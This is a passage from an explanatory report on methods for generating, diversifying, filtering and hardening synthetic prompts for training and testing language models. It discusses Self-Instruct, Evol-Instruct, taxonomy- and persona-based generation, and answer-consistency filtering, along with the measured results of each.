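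Both subjects were on the list of seeds, and the five example conversations included a question about the weather and one about Zhiqing Sun, each with a good reply. The group published the models' answers as examples of failure, so they don't show how often Dromedary went wrong. They suggest that the types were well chosen, since most of the models failed. They also show that training on those types didn't reliably prevent the errors.

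More recent work supports the choice of "current events" for models without search. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), base models had to name the latest winner or host of recurring events, such as the Winter Olympics. They gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81% and an invented one to 15%, and never declined to answer.

The experiment counted an answer as current if it was still correct when the model's training data ended, around 2023 for the OLMo 2 models. This type produces many errors, but events after training are therefore at best a partial explanation for the base models' failures. A likely reason is that earlier winners have had more years of text written about them.

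### How a type list ages

Some questions on a type list become easier as time passes. In 2023, answering the question about the president in 2025 required a prediction, but a model with newer training data may well be able to answer it as a matter of fact. The seed about the 2028 election will also become easier once the result is in the training data.

The correct answer to some questions changes over time. One of the generated instructions asks for the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*, and Dromedary replied that it couldn't predict the future. A good reply today would point out that no season came out that year. The seed about the recent World Cup needs a new reference answer after every tournament, and a test that keeps the old one will mark up-to-date models wrong.

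Web search has affected the list more than the passage of time has. A model that can search may find New York's weather, the name of Apple's vice president of marketing and the publications of Zhiqing Sun, which now include the Dromedary paper. Dromedary had no means of getting the information needed for "questions that require real-time information", but a model with search can get it and may answer well or badly.

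At the start of 2026, many models still answered real-time questions badly. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight leading models on six consecutive days in January. The best two, Doubao-Seed and GLM-4.7, averaged 46%, and most of the models with downloadable weights scored below 40%. Newer models may well do better.

Accuracy was often lowest on questions of middling complexity, rather than on the most complex ones. These questions typically required the model to identify someone or something from a past event and then find its present status, as in the invented example "Which club does the top scorer of the 2022 World Cup play for now?" The models often found the past event but then treated its date as today's, a different cause of error from Dromedary's.

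The researchers then added an instruction to prioritize the current date over any dates found in the search. Accuracy on these questions rose to 40.4%, higher than on the most complex ones. So at least some of the errors came from confusion about dates, which an instruction in the prompt could reduce, whereas Dromedary could not have learned the weather from such an instruction.

Researchers were still studying search-related failures in October 2026. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) covers facts that change quickly, and *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) covers models that fail to use evidence they have already found. A type list written for current models might therefore replace "real-time information" with a narrower type, such as "questions whose search results contain several dates".

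The types about missing context are much less outdated. "What is the best diet for me?" is as incomplete as it was in 2023, because a web search won't reveal the user's allergies. But if the assistant has access to earlier conversations, those may include them, so a tester would have to record what the model had been told about the user as well as whether it could search.

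## What keeps the generated prompts varied?

A type list like Sun and colleagues' steers a generator towards certain kinds of question, but doesn't stop it from repeatedly rewording the same question. This repetition wastes effort in training. It can also make test results misleading, because a model may correctly answer thousands of questions that cover only a small part of a subject.

### Why a generator repeats itself

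A generator produces some ideas more often than others, and it starts each call with no record of what it wrote in earlier ones. If a particular exam question has a 5% chance of appearing in each call, it will appear about 50 times in 1,000 calls. A model that could see the question earlier in the same conversation might write a different one, but pipelines make thousands of separate calls.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how often GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, repeated its earlier ideas. They requested 200 batches of five ideas and calculated the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that were near-duplicates of ideas in the first 50. The share was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science.

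Lingo and Chhajer used embeddings to find near-duplicates. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Lingo and Chhajer counted any pair with a similarity above 0.85 as near-duplicates.

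Models repeat themselves even when a request has many possible answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the comparison is loose because answers to the same request are bound to share a subject. With a sampling method designed to increase variety and a temperature of 2.0, 61% of the pairs still scored above 0.8.

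Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. A developer who alternates between several generators may therefore gain less variety than expected.

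Newer models also repeat certain details. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in response to the instruction "write a story", and half of them contained a lighthouse.

### Where the favourites come from

Base models tend to give more varied answers than the chat models built from them, which suggests that the later stages of training reduce variety. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best way to deal with climate change. They used 64 wordings of the request, sampled 50 answers to each and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. Models that had gone through later training named a narrower range of solutions than their base versions, and the range was narrower still for the larger ones.

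Renewable energy was one of the topics that gained most. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times as high in the large chat models as in the smaller base models. If the base models mentioned it in 20% of their answers, for example, the large chat models would mention it in about 92% of theirs. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer.

The wording of the request may explain some of this. Asking for the best solution in one sentence invites the most widely accepted answer, and a model that gives it every time may just be consistent. But Peter and colleagues also had four commercial models brainstorm solutions that were as different as possible before answering, which only partly helped. The models defaulted to renewable energy less, but they still almost never proposed alternative economic systems, and they proposed clean transport less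 often than before.

Later training may only bring out favourites that the base model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by fine-tuning a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none dealt with the five test topics. The tuned model still had a favourite image for four of the five, so it had probably learned those preferences before fine-tuning.

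The researchers then added one training example per topic. When the example used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about a river 48% of the time. The sandwich comparison became common only after the training set contained five to seven copies of the example.

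With some prompts, the base model produced the same common metaphors even without fine-tuning. When the prompt opened with "Here is a metaphor about time", its metaphors ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before that opening, 87% of its metaphors were about a river. Two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, mostly described time as a thief.

Starting the prompt with a few sample metaphors also made the answers less varied, and samples about nature led to more nature imagery. The examples in a Self-Instruct prompt may likewise both narrow and steer the tasks that follow. The evidence covers only one kind of request and five topics, so it is uncertain how far it applies to exam questions.

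Models can produce more variety than they usually do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models with downloadable weights and found that the poems came closest to human variety when the prompt was rare or unusual. Changing the request should therefore produce more variety than repeating it.

### The arithmetic of coverage

A simple way to vary the request is to list several features of a task and combine their values. For example, ten subjects, 20 kinds of task and five reading levels make 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 combinations. A grid has one prompt for each combination.

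Drawing combinations at random covers far fewer. Each draw misses a given combination with probability 999/1,000, so the chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

On average, about 368 combinations get no prompt, while many others get two or more. Getting at least one prompt for every combination would take about 7,500 random draws on average.

A generator that produces some combinations more often than others leaves even more of them empty. Suppose half its prompts fall on 50 combinations and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 950. Each of the 950 then gets an average of 0.53 prompts, and e^(−0.53), or 59%, of them stay empty, which is 561 combinations. The table shows the average number of empty combinations for this case and some others.

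| How the prompts fall on the 1,000 combinations | Empty after 1,000 prompts | Empty after 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| On a grid | 0 | 0 |
| At random, all equally likely | 368 | 7 |
| Half on 50 favourites | 561 | 68 |
| 80% on 50 favourites | 770 | 332 |

Any set of favourites raises the expected number of empty combinations. If combination *i* has probability pᵢ and there are N prompts, that number is the sum of (1 − pᵢ)^N, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. Writing more prompts is an inefficient way to fill the gaps, since with the strongest favourites in the table, five times as many prompts still leave a third of the combinations empty.

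The empty combinations may be the ones a tester most needs. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), generated conversations are most useful in rare, difficult and safety-relevant situations, which ordinary sampling reaches least often.

One problem with grids is that they grow quickly. A fourth feature with ten values would turn 1,000 combinations into 10,000, some of which would make no sense. Someone also has to choose the features and values.

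### Building a taxonomy

A taxonomy, or tree of topics from broad to narrow, can supply the values. Dromedary's types and topics formed a two-level tree. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, a system in which a model builds deeper trees from a short description of a dataset, such as a set of stories about cats.

The model first splits the description into factors, which are the features that can vary. For the cat stories, these might be the type of cat, the story's format and its intended audience. Simula then expands each factor into a tree, one level at a time:

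1. For each topic, the program asks the model several times for subdivisions and pools the suggestions. Repeating the request gives less obvious subdivisions a better chance to appear. The model sees the original description, the broader topics above this one and the neighbouring topics.
2. In a separate call, the model criticises the pooled list and adds, removes, merges or edits entries.
3. After finishing a level, the model writes a plan for the next one, so that all the branches have a similar amount of detail. Otherwise one branch might go down to individual breeds while another stopped at "small wild cats".

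The program creates prompts by combining topics from several trees. The model decides beforehand which trees belong together and how often to use them, which rules out combinations such as a horror novel for toddlers. Given "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast", the model might write an instruction to compose a haiku about a house cat's adventure. When a combination needs several prompts, the model writes them together, because separate calls would tend to produce the same haiku.

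Davidson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build trees on six subjects and compared them with trees made by experts. The trees built with Simula contained on average 74% to 78% of the experts' entries, while those the same model wrote without it contained 50% to 52%.

The effect on training was less clear. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on data they generated for several subjects. Using the whole tree instead of just its top level did not improve results on law exams and slightly slowed progress on school mathematics. Results improved on every subject when the generator also wrote several scenarios for each combination and made half of them more complex, though some of that gain may come from the added complexity rather than variety.

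### Giving the generator a memory

A taxonomy sets the variety in advance. Lingo and Chhajer instead keep a record of everything the generator has written and use it to shape each new batch. Their program's prompt includes the ten most recent ideas, five ideas from the most crowded part of the collection, and the number of ideas in each category.

The program also adds one of four directions to the prompt, cycling through them in order. Depending on the direction, the model has to fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, or obey an extreme constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to make.

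The program then filters the ideas in two steps. Along with each idea, the model estimates the probability that another model would suggest it, and the program discards ideas at 10% or above. It then compares the embedding of each remaining idea with those of all stored ideas, rejects the idea if any similarity is above 0.85, and otherwise adds it to the record.

Filtering out ideas too similar to earlier ones reduced the share of late near-duplicates to zero for packaging, writing prompts and exam questions, at a cost of about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas. The zero was inevitable, because the filter removes exactly what the measure counts. Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter also compares new tasks with old ones, and neither filter can make the generator produce something new.

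The share of ideas the program rejected as near-duplicates is better evidence, because it measures how repetitive the generator's output was before filtering. The changing prompts reduced that share from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some parts worked poorly. The model invented 707 category labels for 950 packaging ideas, so by the end almost every category looked empty and the instruction to fill the emptiest ones gave little guidance. The model's estimates of how predictable an idea was barely correlated (−0.065) with how close the idea was to the centre of the collection.

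Strict filtering can also leave too little data. Lingo and Chhajer trained small models to sort exam questions into categories. The model trained on the filtered set had only 54 training examples and scored 12.7%, while the one trained on the repetitive set had 355 and scored 83.8%. The comparison also favoured the repetitive set because each model was tested on held-out questions from its own set, which are easier when they resemble the training questions.

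### Asking what is missing

An earlier method, *DATA ADVISOR* (2024), gave the generator a much shorter memory, a list of topics. The method produced harmful requests, which the researchers paired with safe replies and used to train models. In each round, a model added the latest topic to the list in no more than five words, answered the question "What category is not covered in this list?", and then wrote new requests in the missing category.

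The model kept finding new categories for a long time. Of the proposals checked, 75% were new, and the rate fell only from 77% in the first 500 rounds to 71% in the last 500. In the finished prompts, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct. That share never exceeded 42% for prompts from an ordinary Self-Instruct loop.

Those percentages may exaggerate the benefit of looking for gaps. The prompt also included an instruction to avoid words from the examples, which makes word sequences more distinct even if the ideas are similar. The effect on trained models is more convincing evidence. Three base models trained on these prompts gave safe replies more often than the same models trained on Self-Instruct prompts, by an average of 10 percentage points on one set of harmful questions and 5 on another.

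A new category isn't necessarily important. Later rounds produced the categories "Conceptual Discombobulation" and "Threat to Linguistic Diversity", which few users are likely to ask about. The list also recorded only whether a category had appeared, not how many prompts it had, so a single request about self-harm was enough to make the whole subject look covered.

### Varying the person who asks

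Another approach is to include a description of who is supposed to be asking. A request for a mathematics problem might then produce one about fuel costs if the description is of a truck driver, or one about diluting a drug if it is of a nurse. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built a collection of a billion such descriptions, called Persona Hub.

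According to The Decoder, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used two methods to produce a billion persona descriptions, far too many to write by hand. One method derives a persona from a text on the web. The other starts from an existing persona and creates people connected to it, such as a nurse's patient.

A summary of *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation* reports that a 7B model trained on 1.07 million of the resulting mathematics problems scored 64.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, matching a version of GPT-4 from the time. The score shows that the problems were useful for training, but not how much the personas contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same number of problems written without personas.

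In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found that two sets of persona-based instructions were less varied than two sets written by people on all five measures. One measure was the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a file becomes when compressed, and is higher for repetitive text. The ratios were 2.84 and 3.20 for the persona-based sets and 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written ones.

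Instructions generated without personas might have been even more repetitive, so this comparison doesn't show that personas are useless. In a second experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues had models answer 100 creative writing prompts with and without personas. Personas made the larger model's wording more varied, but their detail hardly mattered. The persona "a PR manager" worked about as well as one that added expertise in press releases for influencers. Telling the model to keep to the length of a human answer, without a persona, helped about as much as adding one.

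More recent personas are designed to match a real population. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, which draws on census and other official statistics rather than on web text. NTT DATA used the Japanese version to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on legal questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. Here, too, it is unknown how much of the gain came from the personas. Realistic personas can make the mix of people asking questions more representative, but a generator may still write the same question about inheritance for a farmer in Hokkaido and a banker in Tokyo.

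### How measures of variety can disagree

Researchers usually measure variety by counting repeated words or phrases, calculating the distances between the prompts' embeddings, or sorting the prompts into a taxonomy and counting how many of its topics they cover.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a taxonomy of arithmetic has four nodes: addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One set of prompts contains four addition problems, about a bakery, a football league, a space probe and a tax bill. They share few words and their embeddings are far apart, but they cover only one node. Another set asks "What is 12 plus 4?" and repeats the question for the other three operations. These prompts share most of their words and have similar embeddings, but they cover all four nodes.

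Which set is better depends on the purpose. The first can show that stories about tax confuse a model, and the second that the model can't divide. A tester has to decide which differences matter before choosing a measure.

The same disagreements occur in real data. When Kambhatla and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 personas, the phrases in its answers became more varied, but an embedding-based measure of variety stayed at 0.58. Davidson and colleagues found that existing datasets were sometimes more varied than Simula's by embedding distance, though they almost always reached fewer nodes.

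Even the same kind of measure can rank methods differently when the embedding model changes. Lingo and Chhajer tracked how well each method kept producing ideas that were both surprising and far from earlier ones. With one embedding model, the full method kept 28.5% of its initial score and plain repeated prompting kept 27.0%. With another, the full method kept 28.7% and plain prompting kept 32.7%.

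Counting groups of similar ideas was no more reliable. The full method produced more groups than plain prompting (about 18 versus 11) when a group needed at least five members, but fewer (about 20 versus 33) when three were enough. Any claim that one set is more varied than another needs to include the measure and its settings.

The measures often agree. Fortier and colleagues found that requests whose answers used fewer different words tended to have more similar embeddings, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.78. Measures based on exact phrases agreed less closely with the embeddings.

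### What a taxonomy leaves out

Node coverage gives a tester the clearest guidance, because an empty node shows which prompts to write next. But it only counts nodes already in the tree. If a tree of cats has no branch for big wild cats, no prompt will ask for a story about a lion, and coverage can still reach 100%.

Omissions also compound with each level. A model that finds 90% of the subdivisions at each step will have found about 73% of the topics after three levels (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A deeper tree gives finer control over the topics it includes but can miss more of the subject.

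The tree usually comes from a model as well, and its quality depends on the subject. Simula's version of the periodic table contained 99% of the expert entries, but its tree of animal groups contained 46%, probably because lists of the elements are common while many animal groups rarely appear outside specialist texts. Such gaps would fall on the rare topics that a tester most needs the tree to supply. A target model from the same family may also share the generator's gaps.

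Peter and colleagues' climate results suggest that more familiar topics could be missing too. If alternative economic systems almost vanish from a model's answers, they might also be missing from a tree of climate policies it writes. The risk is probably smaller for a tree, since the prompt asks for a complete list rather than the best solution, but the brainstorming experiment shows that asking for variety doesn't always restore a missing topic.

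The scores for Simula's trees should be read with some caution for a similar reason. A model from the same family as the generator judged which entries matched the experts' and which additions were relevant. Davidson and colleagues also measured coverage with trees that Simula had built. Simula's generator had worked from those trees, which gave its data an advantage over existing datasets compiled by people who had never seen them.

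A developer can reduce these problems by bringing in material from outside the model. Simula can use a sample of real data when it builds a tree, and a person can accept or reject the factors it generates. The developer could also check the finished tree against a syllabus, a professional handbook or a log of users' questions. Those sources have gaps too, but probably not the same ones as the model.

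## How are poor prompts removed and easy ones made harder?

A varied set of prompts can still include questions that make no sense, come with wrong answers, or are answered correctly by every model. Developers filter out the poor ones and have a model rewrite the easy ones to make them harder. These two steps can conflict, because a model's repeated failures on a prompt may mean either that the prompt is faulty or that it is hard.

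### Rules and self-ratings

The filters that use the least compute are rules like those in Self-Instruct. These rules can't separate good answers from bad ones, so some researchers had the model rate its own training data.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started from answers instead of instructions. They collected human-written passages from the web and trained LLaMA to write an instruction that each passage would answer. For example, for a page about diamond cuts, it wrote an instruction to list the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era. They used rules to remove passages that were shorter than 600 or longer than 3,000 characters, repeated themselves, or had headings such as "advertisement".

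A version of LLaMA tuned on 3,200 human-written examples then rated each of the 502,133 pairs from 1 to 5, a step the paper calls self-curation. A pair gets 1 if the answer is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, 3 if it is helpful but reads like a blog post, and 5 if it is a perfect answer from an AI assistant. Much of the scale concerns style, and none of the five descriptions covers factual accuracy. The researchers trained a better model on the top-rated pairs, used it to rerate all the pairs, and kept 41,821, or about 8%.

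The ratings were rough. One author labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 50 of them good. The published error rates imply that the first model selected only about ten pairs, fewer than half of them good. The improved model selected about 42, including 22 good ones, and GPT-4 selected about 52, including 46 good ones.

Even this rough selection helped in training. Models improved steadily with more selected pairs, but not with more unfiltered ones. Only a fifth of the labelled pairs were good, so a selection that is half good is a large improvement, though it would still make a very bad test. Answers that raters prefer can also be wrong. In one example that the paper presents as an improvement in mathematical reasoning, the model calculates that someone who jogs 6 miles in 45 minutes averages 13.33 miles per hour, when the correct speed is 8.

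### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency filtering has a model answer a short-answer question several times and keeps the question if the most common answer makes up at least a certain share of the responses, often half. That answer becomes the reference answer. The assumption is that correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

Sometimes a model repeats the same wrong answer, though. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small, older models 198 graduate-level science questions and sampled 64 answers per question from each model. On the questions where the answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The questions were very hard for these models, so agreement may well be a better sign of correctness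 on easier ones.

### CoT-Self-Instruct

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, had the generator plan each prompt before writing it. CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. The group, mostly at Meta, used the following procedure for questions with checkable answers:

1. The program picks two questions from a pool of 893 difficult seeds.
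2. The generator, Qwen3-4B, studies them and plans a new question of similar difficulty with a single clear answer, such as a number.
3. The generator writes the question, solves it step by step and records its answer.
4. In separate calls, the model answers the finished question several times without seeing the earlier working.
5. The program keeps the question only if the most common of these answers matches the recorded one.

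Yu and colleagues call this filter Answer-Consistency. The recorded answer adds information because the generator wrote it with access to how the question was constructed.

Open-ended requests need a different filter because they have no reference answer. The seeds were requests from real ChatGPT users, and a model had sorted them into eight categories so that the program wouldn't combine a story with a coding task. The generator lists what two seeds from one category have in common, makes a plan and writes a new request. It does this 32 times for each pair of seeds. A model then answers each request several times, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers, grades them. Each request gets the score of its worst answer, and the program keeps the request with the highest score. This helps filter out unclear requests, which are likely to produce at least one bad answer, but it can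 also remove hard requests for the same reason.

Yu and colleagues tested the reasoning questions by training a small base model on each set with reinforcement learning. The table shows each trained model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one science test.

| Training questions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% |
| The seeds | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct, answers written without working | 5,000 | 42.7% |
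| Self-Instruct, answers written with working | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Self-Instruct with working, self-consistency filter | 3,467 | 53.6% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, self-consistency filter | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, Answer-Consistency filter | 2,926 | 57.2% |

Letting the model work out the answers accounts for about seven points of the ten-point gap between plain Self-Instruct and unfiltered CoT-Self-Instruct, and planning the questions accounts for the other 3.5. Filtering the Self-Instruct questions helped about as much as planning did. When every set was cut to 893 questions, the filtered CoT-Self-Instruct set still did better, at 54.2% against 49.1% for unfiltered Self-Instruct with worked-out answers.

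Planning helped more with open-ended requests. The group trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set and had two OpenAI models compare its answers with those of other models. Llama won an average of 47.4% of comparisons after training on Self-Instruct requests, 53.9% after training on planned requests, and 54.7% after training on requests that were both planned and filtered. It won 46.8% with requests written by people and 46.6% when the generator was only told to think before writing, so the improvement seems to depend on the specific steps of finding common elements and making a plan.

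### Evol-Instruct, operation by operation

CoT-Self-Instruct aims to generate new questions roughly as hard as its seeds, while Evol-Instruct, introduced in *WizardLM* (2023), tries to make existing instructions harder. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds, using one of six operations chosen at random each time. The examples below are invented and start from "Suggest a recipe for soup."

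| Operation | What ChatGPT has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more requirement | Suggest a recipe for soup that takes under 20 minutes. |
| Deepen | Ask about the subject in more depth or breadth | Suggest a recipe for soup and explain how each step affects the flavour. |
| Make concrete | Replace general ideas with specific ones | Suggest a recipe for Hungarian fish soup. |
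| Add reasoning steps | Ask for reasoning in several steps | Suggest a recipe for soup and work out the cost per person for six guests. |
| Complicate the input | Add data, such as a table or code | Suggest a recipe for soup that uses only the items in this table. |
| Broaden | Write a rarer instruction of similar difficulty in the same field | Suggest a way to preserve wild garlic. |

The first five operations, called in-depth evolving, use prompts meant to produce something "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT. Most of these prompts allow only 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty increases gradually. The last operation, in-breadth evolving, adds variety.

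The effects of repeated rewriting are easier to see in a question with a definite answer. Here is another invented example, in three steps.

| Step | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | In how many orders can three people sit in a row? | 6 |
| Make concrete | In how many orders can Ana, Ben and Chloe sit in a row of three cinema seats? | 6 |
| Add a constraint | In how many orders can Ana, Ben and Chloe sit in a row of three cinema seats if Ana and Ben refuse to sit together? | 2 |
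| Add reasoning steps | Ana, Ben and Chloe sit in random order in a row of three cinema seats. What is the chance that Ana and Ben are apart on both of two visits? | 1/9 |

The first rewrite makes the question longer without changing the calculation. The second requires the model to rule out some orders, and the third also requires it to turn a count into a probability and square it. All three follow the method's rules.

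The program discards a rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it asks for the same thing as the original.
- ChatGPT's answer to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The original instruction then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. The "sorry" rule treats a short apology as a sign of a bad instruction, but an apology may also be the right reply. The rule could therefore remove many of the questions that Dromedary's type list was designed to produce, such as those about today's weather.

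Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them, and ten annotators compared the resulting model, WizardLM, with others on 218 new instructions. Its win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's, which was trained on the same number of real conversations. ChatGPT did better than WizardLM overall, winning 40.8% of the comparisons between the two and losing 28.0%.

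On the hardest instructions, human annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT by 42.9% to 35.0%, while GPT-4 as judge preferred ChatGPT. *WizardLM* attributes the disagreement partly to people liking tidy formatting. The human result is therefore weak evidence that the model had become better at hard tasks.

ChatGPT also rated the instructions as more difficult after each round, but it had written them itself, and they were only presumed failures.

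### A successor that works with tags

Later methods tried to guide the rewriting more closely. *Tag-Evol* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had a model label the seeds with short tags, such as "conditions on variables", and collected the tags in a pool. For each instruction, the rewriting model receives a random selection of tags and works a set number of them into the text. Using more tags is meant to make the instruction harder in one step rather than over several rounds.

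The researchers trained three base models on the results and averaged their scores on tests of conversation, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Auto Evol-Instruct is a version of Evol-Instruct in which a model has improved the rewriting prompt.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 33.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 |
| Evol-Instruct | 40.0 | 47.4 | 59.0 |
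| Auto Evol-Instruct | 41.4 | 48.0 | 60.4 |
| Tag-Evol | 43.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |

Evol-Instruct helped the two weaker models a good deal but gave Qwen2.5 no average gain, even with three times as much data as the seeds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the seeds covered what Qwen2.5 had already learned and that rewriting them one at a time added too little new material.

### Harder, or only more demanding?

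The published rewrites support that explanation. After three rounds of Evol-Instruct, "Reverse the string given in the input" became a request to reverse a hexadecimal string, describe the recursive steps and analyse the running time. The answer has to cover more, but the programming task is still to reverse a string.

Some rewrites make part of a task easier. Auto Evol-Instruct turned a simple algebra exercise into a request to expand (x − a)(x + 2 + b + ax)(x² + 4a) under several conditions. One condition is a = x + 1, which reduces the first bracket to −1. Another concerns a variable c that doesn't appear in the expression.

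Human raters don't always find rewritten tasks harder than the originals. For *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience rated the difficulty of coding tasks from 1 to 5. They did not consistently rate Evol-Instruct's rewrites as harder, while tasks from CodeEvo's own method, which guides the generator with keywords, averaged about 3.5. With only five raters, this is limited evidence, and the ratings measure how hard the tasks looked rather than how often anyone failed them.

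A model can score lower on rewritten tasks even if they don't test more skill. Suppose a model obeys any one formatting rule 95% of the time, and its slips are independent. It will obey five rules at once 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and ten rules 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Going from one rule to ten lowers its score by more than a third, although no single rule is harder. Length can have the same effect, since every extra paragraph is another chance to miss a detail. Following many rules at once is a useful ability, but a test of it shouldn't count as a test of mathematics. A tester can check whether the extra rules or text lowered the score by giving the model the same problem without them.

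An ambiguous question can lower a model's score even when the model makes no mistake. The answer to "In how many ways can three people sit at a table?" is 6 if the chairs are distinct, and 2 if the table is round and only the order around it matters. If the reference answer is 2, a grader will mark 6 wrong, and the question will look hard.

Ambiguous problem statements accounted for some of the errors models made on problems from *InfoSynth* (2026), a system for generating coding problems. After a model clarified the ambiguous cases, accuracy rose by 5–15% for most of the models tested. The researchers checked 100 problems from each dataset by hand and found that none of the core questions had changed.

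OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, solved 48.5% of the clarified problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lighter model, solved 49.1%. A reasoning model should normally do better on difficult programming problems, so some of the failures may still have come from flaws in the problems rather than a lack of skill.

### When a filter removes the failures

A filter that requires agreement can remove exactly the prompts a tester wants. Suppose a generator writes, "In how many orders can four people sit in a row if two of them refuse to sit together?" There are 24 orders in all, and the two people are together in 12 of them, so the answer is 12. A model that doesn't count both orders of the pair will subtract only 6 and answer 18.

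The table shows four possible outcomes when the generator records an answer and the model then answers the question eight times.

| Recorded answer | Eight sampled answers | Answer-Consistency | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 seven times, 18 once | Keeps the question | A sound question that the model usually gets right |
| 12 | 18 six times, 12 twice | Discards it | The tester loses a real failure |
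| 18 | 12 seven times, 18 once | Discards it | The tester avoids a wrong reference answer |
| 18 | 18 six times, 12 twice | Keeps it | Correct answers will count as wrong |

In both discarded cases, the program can detect that the recorded answer differs from the most common one, but not which is right. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the discarded questions as "either incorrectly labeled or too difficult". Self-consistency filtering at 50% would keep the question in all four cases, but would use 18 as the reference answer in two of them.

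If the same model generates the questions and is tested on them, Answer-Consistency keeps only questions on which its most common answer matches the reference. The model would therefore get a nearly perfect score by majority vote. The test could still reveal unreliable answers, because a question whose reference answer is 12 passes if the model answers 12 three times and gives five different wrong answers, even though five of its eight attempts are wrong. A different target model might also fail on these questions more often.

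The filter removed 2,074 of the 5,000 planned questions, but it's unclear from the count how many were faulty and how many were hard. Another of the group's experiments suggests that wrong recorded answers can be a major cause of removal. In that experiment, the generator wrote its questions and answers without any working, and only 646 of 5,000 questions passed. Losing some good questions along with the faulty ones is acceptable when a developer is training a model. When the questions are for testing, a person or a stronger model should check the discarded ones, since some may expose the failures the test was meant to find.

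*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty more directly. Its target model, a version of Gemma 2 9B, attempted each generated mathematics problem 16 times. The solve rate is the share of attempts that match the recorded answer. The program kept problems with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9, or 2 to 14 matches. Most problems had no matches, and on average about 80,000 of 320,000 remained.

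Among the problems the model could sometimes solve, the harder ones were more likely to be faulty. The researchers found this by comparing the recorded answers with those of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison probably overstates the trend, because Gemini is also more likely to make mistakes on hard problems. With about 33,000 training examples, training on the hardest selection still gave a score more than 2.5 points higher on a mathematics test than training on the easiest.

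Generating new problems from the hardest existing ones worked less well than always generating them from the original seeds. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that faulty problems, which look hard, were chosen as starting points and led to more faulty problems.

### Checking validity and difficulty separately

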